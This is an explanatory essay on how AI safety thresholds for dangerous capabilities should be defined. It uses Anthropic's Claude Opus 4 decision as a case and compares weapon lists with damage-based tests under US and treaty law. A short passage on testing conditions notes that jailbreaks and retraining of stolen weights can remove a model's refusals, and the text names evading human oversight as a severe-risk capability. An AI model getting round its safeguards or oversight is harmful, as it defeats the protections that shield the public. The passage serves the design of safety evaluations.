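# Defining Thresholds for Controls on Dangerous AI Capabilities: Lists of Weapon Types or Expected Damage

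## What a trigger threshold is and what it must define

In AI governance, a trigger threshold is a stated condition that requires stronger safeguards, restricted release or a halt once a model meets it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, write such thresholds into their safety policies, and lawmakers have begun to require them. The drafters of a threshold must define what counts as dangerous. A list-based definition names weapon types, agents or materials, regardless of how much damage a given use of them would do. Under a harm-based definition, the threshold is an amount of damage, or a probability together with an amount, regardless of how the damage is caused.

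A decision Anthropic faced in May 2025 shows why a threshold's wording matters. The AI company was about to release a new model, Claude Opus 4. Under its safety policy at the time, a model would reach the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying one. The company's previous model had stayed well short of that, but Opus 4 was harder to classify. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of weapons work, and that outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

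Anthropic had also tested the model in trials that gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and it lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude, especially those with Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet.

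Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because a good plan on paper is not yet a weapon and the threshold did not quantify "significantly". Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that under the policy, the stricter safeguards applied both to a model that reached the threshold and to one that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. So Anthropic released the model under the stricter tier as a precaution, and kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if further testing showed that it did not need them.

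### If-then commitments

Anthropic was applying an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, defines this roughly as a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to build them. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the future can accept the same promise. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon also expect safeguards soon, while those who think it may never arrive expect to pay for some testing and little else. The promise also gives test designers a definite capability to test for, and security teams can learn from it what they will have to build before a given model exists.

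The practice began with AI companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR itself, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and dates the first policy, Anthropic's, to September 2023. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

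Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The commitments are voluntary and leave the content of the thresholds almost entirely to the companies. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the context of deployment or other relevant factors. The thresholds should align with the international agreements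 that bind the company's home government, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union were more specific a day later. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names a capability that could pose severe risks, which is meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It cites the treaties that ban those weapons. It also names a model's ability to evade human oversight, which is not a weapon type. The summit therefore produced a severity test that did not specify what counts as severe, and a partial list of what might count.

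### The parts of a threshold

The phrase "if capability X" contains several conditions, and if the drafter leaves any of them undefined, someone else will have to settle it later. Here is the threshold from the Opus 4 case, broken into its parts. The baseline and the release conditions come from the company's trial.

| Element | What the drafter must settle | Anthropic's answer in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
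| Dangerous outcome | What must the model help bring about? | Someone obtains, produces or deploys a CBRN weapon |
| Actor | Whom does it help? | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background |
| Amount of help | How much help is enough? | "Significantly" |
| Baseline | Help compared with what? | The internet without the model |
| Release conditions | In what state do testers examine the model? | Safeguards removed |
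| Control | What must the developer then do? | Apply the stricter tier of deployment and security safeguards |

The choice of actor determines how capable a model must be to cross the threshold. A novice lacks nearly all of an expert's knowledge, so patient, competent guidance could make a real difference. A state weapons programme has its own experts and would gain only from something they could not do themselves, which is why Anthropic wrote a separate, higher threshold for that case. Industry has mostly started with the novice. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large developers set up, describes a consensus threshold for models that significantly enable non-experts to create biological threats. The reasoning is that if a model can replace an expert adviser, far more people could make a serious attempt.

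Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of success over what they could do without it. If that chance is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, one can report uplift as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁/p₀, and the two can leave very different impressions. Suppose that 2 attempts in 100 succeed without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it. The model has tripled the success rate, but 94 attempts in 100 still fail. Whether it has crossed the threshold depends on how the threshold is worded. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives an example based on whether the malicious actor would have "a substantial chance" of succeeding, which is a test of p₁ alone. The primer's ideal experiment would test both whether novices with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they outperform a control group without it, but nobody could run it because it would mean making and releasing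 real weapons.

Uplift means nothing until someone fixes the baseline, which is what the control group stands for. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight participants and basic, harmless protocols, and found no evidence of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, and when the control group does well there is not much room left for a model to add anything. (The protocols were easy and eight people are very few, so the trial settles little either way.)

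A threshold must also specify whether its baseline changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes a static historical standard, set at one point in time, from an assessment of marginal risk, which counts only what the new model adds. OpenAI's 2025 policy uses a static baseline, comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. The choice matters more as models improve. If each new model is compared with all those already on the market, every release can add too little risk to count as significant, though the last may be far more dangerous than anything available when the series began. A static baseline avoids this problem, but it can hold a developer responsible for help that people could by then get from a competitor.

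A threshold must also specify whether the model is tested with its safeguards in place. Commercial models normally refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get round the refusals with a jailbreak, a pattern of prompts that defeats the model's restrictions. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, can also remove the refusals by further training. Testing without safeguards therefore measures what a thief or skilled jailbreaker would get from the model, while testing with them measures what an ordinary user gets. The Frontier Model Forum report sets an "enabling" capability threshold for the unprotected model and a further threshold for whether the protected model is safe enough to deploy or train further. Testers also have to try hard, because a model that fails a test may pass it with better prompts, more training or access to more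 tools, and a weak attempt can make the model look less capable than it is.

The consequences of crossing a threshold vary considerably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats a threshold as the point at which a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer sets much stricter conditions. Under these, a developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may keep the model at all only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. The controls also need not match the trigger exactly. Anthropic's threshold covered four classes of weapon, but the automated filters it switched on for Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons.

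### Where lists and damage compete

A list of weapon types and a level of expected damage are alternative ways to fill in the first row of the table, and the other rows can stay the same. For example, suppose a model crosses a threshold when, tested without safeguards, it gives a person with an undergraduate science degree significant help, beyond what the internet offers, to do a certain thing. That thing could be "make a biological or chemical weapon" or "cause an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people". Both versions are capability thresholds because they describe something a model can help someone do, and both need an actor, a baseline and a test.

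A threshold defined by weapon types covers a crude chemical weapon even if it would probably hurt only its maker, but excludes an attack on a hospital's computers, however many patients die. If the threshold is defined by expected damage instead, the hospital attack counts when enough patients are likely to die, and the chemical weapon doesn't. People often have a level of damage in mind when they name a weapon type. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, explain Anthropic's threshold with the example of pandemic bioweapons, but the threshold's wording also covers a radiological device that might injure a few people.

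A harm-based definition can use either a damage floor or expected harm. A damage floor sets a minimum size for a single event, without specifying a probability. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, uses a floor of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible events, of each event's probability multiplied by its damage, usually per year. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an event that kills 10,000 people adds ten expected deaths a year, the same as an event certain to kill ten people every year. A floor of 50 would cover the first event but not the second.

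Drafters can also use expected damage to choose which capabilities a threshold should cover, before they write it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of costing more than $10 billion. One capability he proposed on this basis was advising a non-expert on a "catastrophically damaging" chemical or biological weapon, though the wording doesn't include the dollar amounts.

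### Capability, risk and computing power

The thresholds discussed here are capability thresholds, which state what a model can do or help someone do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes them from risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold states how much probability and severity of harm is too much. For example, it might say that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold with a damage floor is still not a risk threshold, because it sets no limit on probability. Risk also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how able they are and how well society can defend itself. A compute threshold is set in terms of the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act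 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk, capability a better proxy but harder to measure, and risk the thing that actually matters, though nobody can yet estimate it reliably. They would use compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger, with risk thresholds helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

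### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what conduct is allowed. A standard, such as a requirement to drive with reasonable care, leaves a judge or an official to decide afterwards whether someone's conduct met it.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and his successor revoked, contained both a general definition and a precise one. Its main definition was general, covering models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Until the Department of Commerce wrote a more technical definition, a precise placeholder covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers can check their own records to see whether a model meets the placeholder. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute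 for Law & AI, points out that nobody can apply the main definition with similar certainty. The paper suggests that such general wording is more typical of a statute, and that precise criteria may fit better in agency regulations, which officials can update more easily.

Lists correspond only loosely to rules, and damage thresholds only loosely to standards. A schedule of named chemicals is a rule, but "biological weapon" needs some interpretation, and "significantly assist" needs a great deal. A threshold of 50 deaths looks as precise as a speed limit, and a court could count the deaths after a disaster. Before a model is released, there are no deaths to count, so someone has to judge what the model might lead to. Under a voluntary policy, the developer makes that judgment, as Anthropic had to with Opus 4.

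## How weapons law defines what it forbids

When an AI company writes "chemical weapon" or "biological weapon" into a safety policy, it uses a term that treaty negotiators and legislators have already defined several times, not always in the same way. Some of these definitions are lists, but most of the important legal texts define a weapon at least partly by what its holder intends to do with it, by how many people it could hurt, or both.

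### Weapons of mass destruction in American law

Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The weapon need not cause mass destruction. The definition covers weapons designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals, weapons involving a biological agent or toxin, weapons designed to release radiation "at a level dangerous to human life", and any "destructive device".

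The phrase "destructive device" comes from gun control law. Under section 921 of the same title, it means a bomb, grenade, mine or similar device that works by explosion, fire or poison gas, and most guns with a barrel more than half an inch wide also qualify. Where there are minimum sizes, they are small. A missile, for example, qualifies if it carries more than a quarter of an ounce of explosive. Federal prosecutors could therefore charge Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction after two pressure-cooker bombs killed three people at the 2013 Boston Marathon. They had earlier charged Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab with attempting to use one, after he tried to blow up an airliner in 2009 with a bomb in his underwear and badly burned only himself. The airliner carried nearly 300 people, but the charge did not depend on how many were aboard.

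Damage matters at sentencing, where the court may impose the death penalty only if someone died. But the number of victims doesn't affect whether the device counts as a weapon of mass destruction.

Congress has had to rewrite this list repeatedly. In 1994 the statute covered "poison gas", which on its face leaves out toxic liquids and powders, and "a disease organism", which leaves out toxins, the poisons that living things produce. In 1996 Congress replaced "poison gas" with broader chemical wording, and another amendment that year brought in toxins by a different route. In 2002 Congress replaced "a disease organism" with a cross-reference to the biological weapons statute. It removed chemical weapons from the list in 1998, when they got their own statute, and restored them in 2004.

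In 1996 Congress gave the same term a different meaning in section 2302 of title 50 of the U.S. Code. That section defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that "is intended, or has the capability" to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" by releasing toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. The definition leaves out ordinary explosives, so the Boston bombs would not qualify. Congress did not say how many people make up a significant number. Either intent or capability is enough, so the definition covers a dud whose maker meant it to kill thousands, and a device that could kill thousands even if nobody has yet decided to use it.

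"Significant" is about as vague here as "significantly" was in the threshold that Anthropic had to apply to Claude Opus 4. The vagueness causes less trouble here because the chapter requires the President and federal agencies to prepare for attacks with such weapons, and no criminal penalty depends on the definition. An agency can draw up an emergency plan without deciding whether thirty people is a significant number.

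The American armed forces have a third definition. Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, quotes a military definition under which the term means CBRN weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties". This combines a list of weapon types with a threshold for harm, and it excludes conventional bombs. An American prosecutor and an American military officer could therefore disagree about whether a pressure-cooker bomb is a weapon of mass destruction, and each would be correct under their own definition.

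Congress chose a weaker test of effect for radiological devices. Section 2332h of title 18 of the U.S. Code covers, among other things, any device "capable of and designed or intended to endanger human life" by releasing radiation. A harmless fake would not meet this test, but there is no minimum number of people who must be endangered.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and binding on nearly every country, uses a "general purpose criterion", which defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list of forbidden substances. Article II (in the text hosted by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats) counts toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if the types and quantities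 fit those purposes.

The definition starts with toxic chemicals, meaning any chemicals whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals. It sets no minimum dose or number of victims, and it covers many useful substances. Most of these then fall under the exception for permitted purposes. Those purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

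Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is not a chemical weapon, but it becomes one if somebody acquires it to release in a crowd. A list of chemicals could not separate the two cases, because the gas is the same in both.

If the rule depended only on intention, a government could escape it by claiming good intentions. The condition about types and quantities makes that harder, because an inspector can compare the amount in the store with the stated reason for having it. A laboratory that develops antidotes may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it has no use for several tonnes. The quantity therefore serves as evidence of purpose, not as a measure of damage. The Convention sets no amount above which a chemical is automatically a weapon or below which it cannot be one, so even a gram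 held for murder is a chemical weapon.

The definition of a chemical weapon also covers munitions and equipment specifically designed for chemical attacks. It applies to the parts "together or separately", so a shell designed to disperse nerve agent is a chemical weapon even when empty.

### What the schedules are for

The Convention's three schedules, which many people have in mind when they describe chemical weapons law as list-based, identify chemicals for verification. According to the *Annex on Chemicals* published by the OPCW, which administers the Convention, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A scheduled chemical can be legal to hold, as with the antidote laboratory's few grams, and a chemical on none of the schedules, such as chlorine, can still be a weapon.

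A chemical's schedule determines how closely governments and inspectors must watch it. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include the nerve agent sarin, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A plant generally has to declare its production of a Schedule 3 chemical, such as the industrial chemical phosgene, only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. Even verification isn't wholly confined to the lists, since large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also declare themselves and can be inspected.

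The guidelines for placing a chemical on a schedule combine danger with ordinary usefulness:

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the Convention's aims | "High" | "Significant" | "A risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "Would" enable use as a weapon | "Could" enable it | "Might" enable it |
| Legitimate use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |

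Past use or stockpiling as a weapon also counts towards putting a chemical on Schedule 1 or 3. Close chemical resemblance to something already on Schedule 1 counts towards that schedule, and importance as a precursor can count towards any of the three. The negotiators wrote that all of these criteria shall "be taken into account", but gave no formula or score for combining them. Somebody has to weigh, for example, how poisonous a chemical is against how much factories need it.

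These criteria are partly about the harm a substance is suited to do, given its properties. They don't involve estimating how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. Once governments have made their judgment, a plant manager can look up the chemical instead of having to judge it herself.

The lists also cover more than they seem to, because some entries name a family of related chemicals. Under the Annex, every combination of the specified variants counts as listed unless it is explicitly exempted. The negotiators still did not rely on families to catch everything. When governments added a further group of nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, after an attack with one of them in England, they changed what countries had to declare, but using those agents to poison people was already illegal under Article II.

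### A doorknob in Pennsylvania

The United States copied the general purpose criterion into its criminal law. Under section 229F of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Section 229 forbids anyone to knowingly develop, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use a chemical weapon, or to "assist or induce, in any way" someone else to do so. The penalty is imprisonment for any term of years, or death or life imprisonment if someone dies as a result.

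Taken literally, this covers a great many petty crimes, including one by Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist. After Bond learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant, she repeatedly dusted the woman's mailbox, front doorknob and car door handles with a toxic chemical, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The woman suffered a minor burn, which she easily treated with water, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence.

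The prosecutors' reading seems to fit the definition. In its brief, the Department of Justice summarised a chemical weapon as a toxic chemical that can "cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm", unless someone intends it for an exempt purpose, such as a peaceful one. Bond's chemicals could do those things, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. The definition has no minimum quantity, so the small amount did not exempt them.

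All nine justices of the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in her favour in June 2014. Roberts began the majority opinion in *Bond v. United States* with John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers blinded by mustard gas, and throughout the opinion he contrasted such injuries with a burn on somebody's thumb. The majority had three main reasons for refusing to apply the definition literally. First, an ordinary speaker would not call what Bond did the use of a chemical weapon. Second, the literal reading would make anyone who misused a household chemical guilty of one of the most serious federal crimes. Third, the states normally deal with local assaults, not the federal government, and the Court wanted a clearer sign that Congress had meant to change that.

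Willamette Law Online's *Bond v. United States* (2014) records that six justices, including Roberts, joined the majority opinion, while Scalia, Thomas and Alito agreed only with the result. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for limits on federal power, these three thought that the statute did cover Bond's conduct and was therefore unconstitutional. Their reading of the text was stronger, because the majority had to rely on the ordinary meaning of a term that Congress had defined.

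The Court added something closer to a sense of proportion than a minimum level of damage, and the size of the possible harm was only part of it. The Court also considered the kind of chemical, the way Bond used it and the setting, and it gave no number that a later court could apply. The majority left the government free to prosecute assassinations, which may have a single victim, as well as terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering.

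The ruling also leaves the Convention's definition as broad as it was. In a passage quoted in *Bond Dissolves With Federalism* (Blackman, 2014), the majority said it had no need to interpret the Convention, because the statute, unlike the treaty, has to fit the American division of power between the federal government and the states.

A company writing its own AI policy doesn't have to respect that division of power, but its threshold can be too broad in the same way. Suppose the threshold is a model that can help a novice make "a chemical weapon". If the phrase is read as the prosecutors read it, advice on which common chemicals burn the skin is enough, and almost any chatbot crosses the threshold. No company reads its threshold that way, because companies assume, as the Court did in Bond's case, that a chemical weapon is something much worse. But that assumption is unwritten, and readers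 may not all share it.

### Biological agents

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it forbids by purpose and has no schedules. Under Article I, countries promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban applies to weapons and equipment designed to use agents or toxins for hostile ends. The article covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes viruses built in a laboratory as well as natural ones. As in the chemical treaty, the ban doesn't depend on the amount of damage, so a country that made an agent to give enemy soldiers a mild fever would violate it.

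The treaty also has no inspectors. In the 1990s governments negotiated over a protocol that would have created some. The ban had applied without a list of agents since 1975, but nobody had found a way to organise inspections without one, so the draft protocol included lists to settle which laboratories would have to declare their work. The talks collapsed in 2001.

American criminal law follows the treaty closely. Section 175 of title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. Section 178 defines a biological agent as any microorganism or infectious substance that can cause death, disease or another biological malfunction in a living organism, spoil food, water or materials, or harm the environment. Common cold viruses and bread mould both meet that definition. Whether an act is a crime therefore depends almost entirely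 on the phrase "for use as a weapon", which covers any purpose other than protection, research or other peaceful purposes.

A prosecutor then has to prove the purpose, which can be difficult. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime, and prosecutors instead won a fraud conviction over the order. Congress responded in 1996 by telling health officials to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. In 2001 it also created a lesser offence of possessing an agent "of a type or in a quantity" not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, so that prosecutors no longer had to prove a plan to attack anyone.

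The list grew into the select agent regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register, put its staff through FBI background checks, meet security rules and admit inspectors. Some weakened strains and small amounts of certain toxins are exempt. These requirements depend on whether the agent is listed, not on whether anyone suspects the laboratory, so even a university vaccine team must register to keep a listed agent.

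For human diseases, Congress told the health department to choose agents by considering how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, what treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else the department thinks relevant, such as the needs of children. The department must review the list at least every two years. Officials also keep a top tier, with stricter security, for agents whose deliberate misuse poses the greatest risk of mass casualties or of devastating effects on the economy or public confidence. They judge damage and, to some extent, probability in advance, for the agent in general, and then list the agent by name. Karnofsky used his dollar figures in much the same way.

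The select agent list is also the clearest case of a list creating a crime by itself. Possessing a listed agent without registering is an offence, whatever the reason. But the offence is essentially operating without a licence, and it carries up to five years in prison, compared with up to life for a biological weapon. It also depends on the statute referring correctly to the list. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing the toxin ricin without registration because Congress had let the statute's cross-reference to the list go out of date. Congress corrected it a year later. A charge of possessing ricin for use as a weapon would not have needed the cross-reference.

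### The definition of 1948

The oldest official definition of weapons of mass destruction in wide use combines a list with a test of effect. In August 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments had to decide which weapons it would handle and which it would leave to the separate commission on atomic energy. It defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others listed.

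The test of effect applies only to weapons that did not yet exist in 1948. In March 1945, American aircraft burned much of Tokyo with incendiary bombs and killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night, which is comparable to what the atomic bombs did. Incendiary bombs were still classed as conventional weapons in 1948 and afterward, while a small chemical shell that might kill a dozen soldiers was a weapon of mass destruction because of its type. The commission was dividing work between two committees, and a somewhat arbitrary line was good enough for that purpose as long as it was clear.

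The clause about future weapons covers any new weapon whose effect is comparable to that of the atomic bomb *or* the other weapons on the list. Those weapons differ enormously in effect, since an atomic bomb can destroy a city while a radiological device might contaminate a few streets. A great many inventions would qualify if the standard were the least destructive listed weapon, but hardly any would if it were the atomic bomb. The commission did not say which standard applies, and it did not set a threshold number of deaths.

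Later treaties used the term without defining it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, forbids countries from placing nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit around the Earth, but does not specify the other kinds.

W. Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, collected dozens of definitions in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"* (2012). Some official definitions equate the term with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others add radiological weapons, and some also add high explosives, as section 2332a does. Still others require that a weapon be able to cause mass destruction or mass casualties, and the broadest cover any means of causing massive disruption, which could include a cyberattack. Carus favoured a definition based on the 1948 one because it had the longest diplomatic history and American treaty commitments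 rested on that understanding of the term.

Carus's survey suggests that citing weapons law does not by itself make an AI threshold precise. "Weapon of mass destruction" is a particularly poor term to borrow, because texts differ on whether it covers a hand grenade or a cyberattack. "Chemical weapon" and "biological weapon" have much more stable meanings because they are based on two treaties with nearly universal membership, though those treaties mainly stabilize the role of purpose in deciding what counts as a weapon.

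### Type, purpose and effect compared

| Text | What it covers | Does purpose matter? | Does the amount of damage matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2332a | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons; bombs and other destructive devices | Partly, through "designed or intended" | No, though a death raises the penalty |
| 50 U.S.C. 2302 | Weapons that release toxic chemicals, disease organisms or radiation | Intent is one of two ways to qualify | Yes: a "significant number" of people |
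| 18 U.S.C. 229F | Any toxic chemical; specially designed munitions and equipment | Yes | Not in the text; *Bond* excludes a minor local assault |
| 18 U.S.C. 175 and 178 | Almost any harmful microorganism or toxin | Yes | No |
| Select agent regulations | Named agents and toxins | No | Only when officials choose the agents |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article II | Any toxic chemical; specially designed munitions and equipment | Yes | No |
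| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Named chemicals and families | Only when governments choose the chemicals | Toxicity matters when governments choose the chemicals |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article I | Any biological agent or toxin; weapons designed to use them | Yes | No |
| UN definition of 1948 | Atomic, radioactive, lethal chemical and lethal biological weapons; comparable future weapons | No | Only for future weapons |

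Weapons law therefore relies on lists less than people often say. Only the schedules and the select agent regulations list specific substances, and both mostly determine who must declare, register and admit inspectors. The prohibitions themselves cover broad types, which they narrow by purpose. Definitions that include the amount of damage, such as those in section 2302 and the UN text, set no numerical threshold and mainly guide planning or divide responsibilities.

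This arrangement has a practical reason. An inspector or a laboratory manager has to know whether a rule applies before anyone has done anything wrong, and can find out by checking a list of names. Purpose is a workable test for prosecutors because they usually come in later, when they have a particular person to investigate and evidence such as messages, purchases and perhaps a confession.

An AI developer applying a capability threshold is in the same position as the inspector. It tests a model before release, without knowing who will use it, and the model may give the same explanation of how a toxin acts on the body to a medical student and a poisoner. The purpose of a waterworks exempts its chlorine, but a model has no single purpose that could exempt its harmless uses. A drafter who borrows the treaties' broad categories therefore needs something other than purpose to limit them. One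 option is to specify the actor, so that testers measure how far someone trying to build a weapon would get with the model's help. Another is to decide in advance which substances and tasks are dangerous enough to name, as governments did for the schedules and the select agents.

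## The case for defining thresholds by listed weapon types

It is hard to find anyone who argues that an AI threshold should be only a list of weapon types. Four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, came close in April 2024, when they proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). But no treaty lists "cyber" as a weapon type, and the senators limited their proposal to "extreme risks", which is a judgment about damage. In *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, urged the senators to add to their list AI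 systems that people cannot control.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a group of Chinese and Western scientists, also listed weapons. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would forbid AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Treaties had already defined these weapons. The scientists had no such treaty definition to use for cyberattacks, so they set that threshold by damage, at "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

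The case for lists therefore has to come from people who defend parts of it, and some of them would reject the whole.

### Certainty before release

The most common argument is that developers can know in advance what a list covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how, when a law's coverage is unclear, some companies overcomply out of caution, while others undercomply without meaning to and are punished for it. The public is also less protected, and there is more litigation over what the law covers.

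Suppose a new model is very good at chemistry. If the threshold is help with chemical weapons, its developer can hire specialists in them and start testing. Under a threshold of "a serious danger to the public", the developer would first have to think about illegal drugs, explosives, contaminated food and industrial accidents, and guess which of these a regulator will care about.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a handbook chapter on regulating frontier AI, agrees that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. But it recommends that lawmakers begin mainly with high-level principles, because specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter allows for some specific rules from the start, and weapons look like a good candidate. Its argument for principles is weaker where regulators know what behaviour they want, and they are fairly sure that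 they want to prevent novices from making nerve agents.

Thresholds based on technical measures can go out of date, as American export controls on supercomputers did. In the 1990s, these controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of operations it could theoretically perform per second. *Legal Considerations* recounts that ordinary computers soon became that fast and the Clinton administration had to raise the number repeatedly. Eventually the measure became useless, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A list of weapon types should stay current for longer because it describes what people want to prevent, not the technology that might bring it about. Sarin, for example, will be as poisonous in ten years as it is now, though the tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon will go out of date much faster.

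Developers also need to know more than which weapons a threshold covers. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's doubt was about the word "significantly" in its threshold, not about which weapons counted.

### When a precise rule pays for itself

A precise list takes work to write, so someone has to decide whether it is worth writing. The usual analysis of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992). It treats the difference between rules and standards as mainly one of timing, which determines who does the work. Someone writing a rule has to find out beforehand which conduct is dangerous, so rules usually take more work to create. Standards usually take more work to use, because everyone who must obey or enforce one has to figure out what it means in the case at hand.

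This makes frequency important. Let F be the extra cost of drafting the rule, n the number of times people will apply it, s the cost of applying a standard once, and r the cost of applying the rule once. If behaviour would be the same either way, the rule is cheaper overall when

F < n(s − r).

Suppose, for illustration, that writing a list of weapons and building tests for it costs $20 million more than writing "serious danger to the public", and that assessing one model costs $3 million under the vague wording and $1 million under the list. The list saves $2 million per assessment, so it recovers its extra cost after ten. About a dozen companies publish safety policies, and several of them release more than one model a year, so they would soon reach ten assessments. If only one company ever assessed one model, it would be cheaper to let that company use its judgment.

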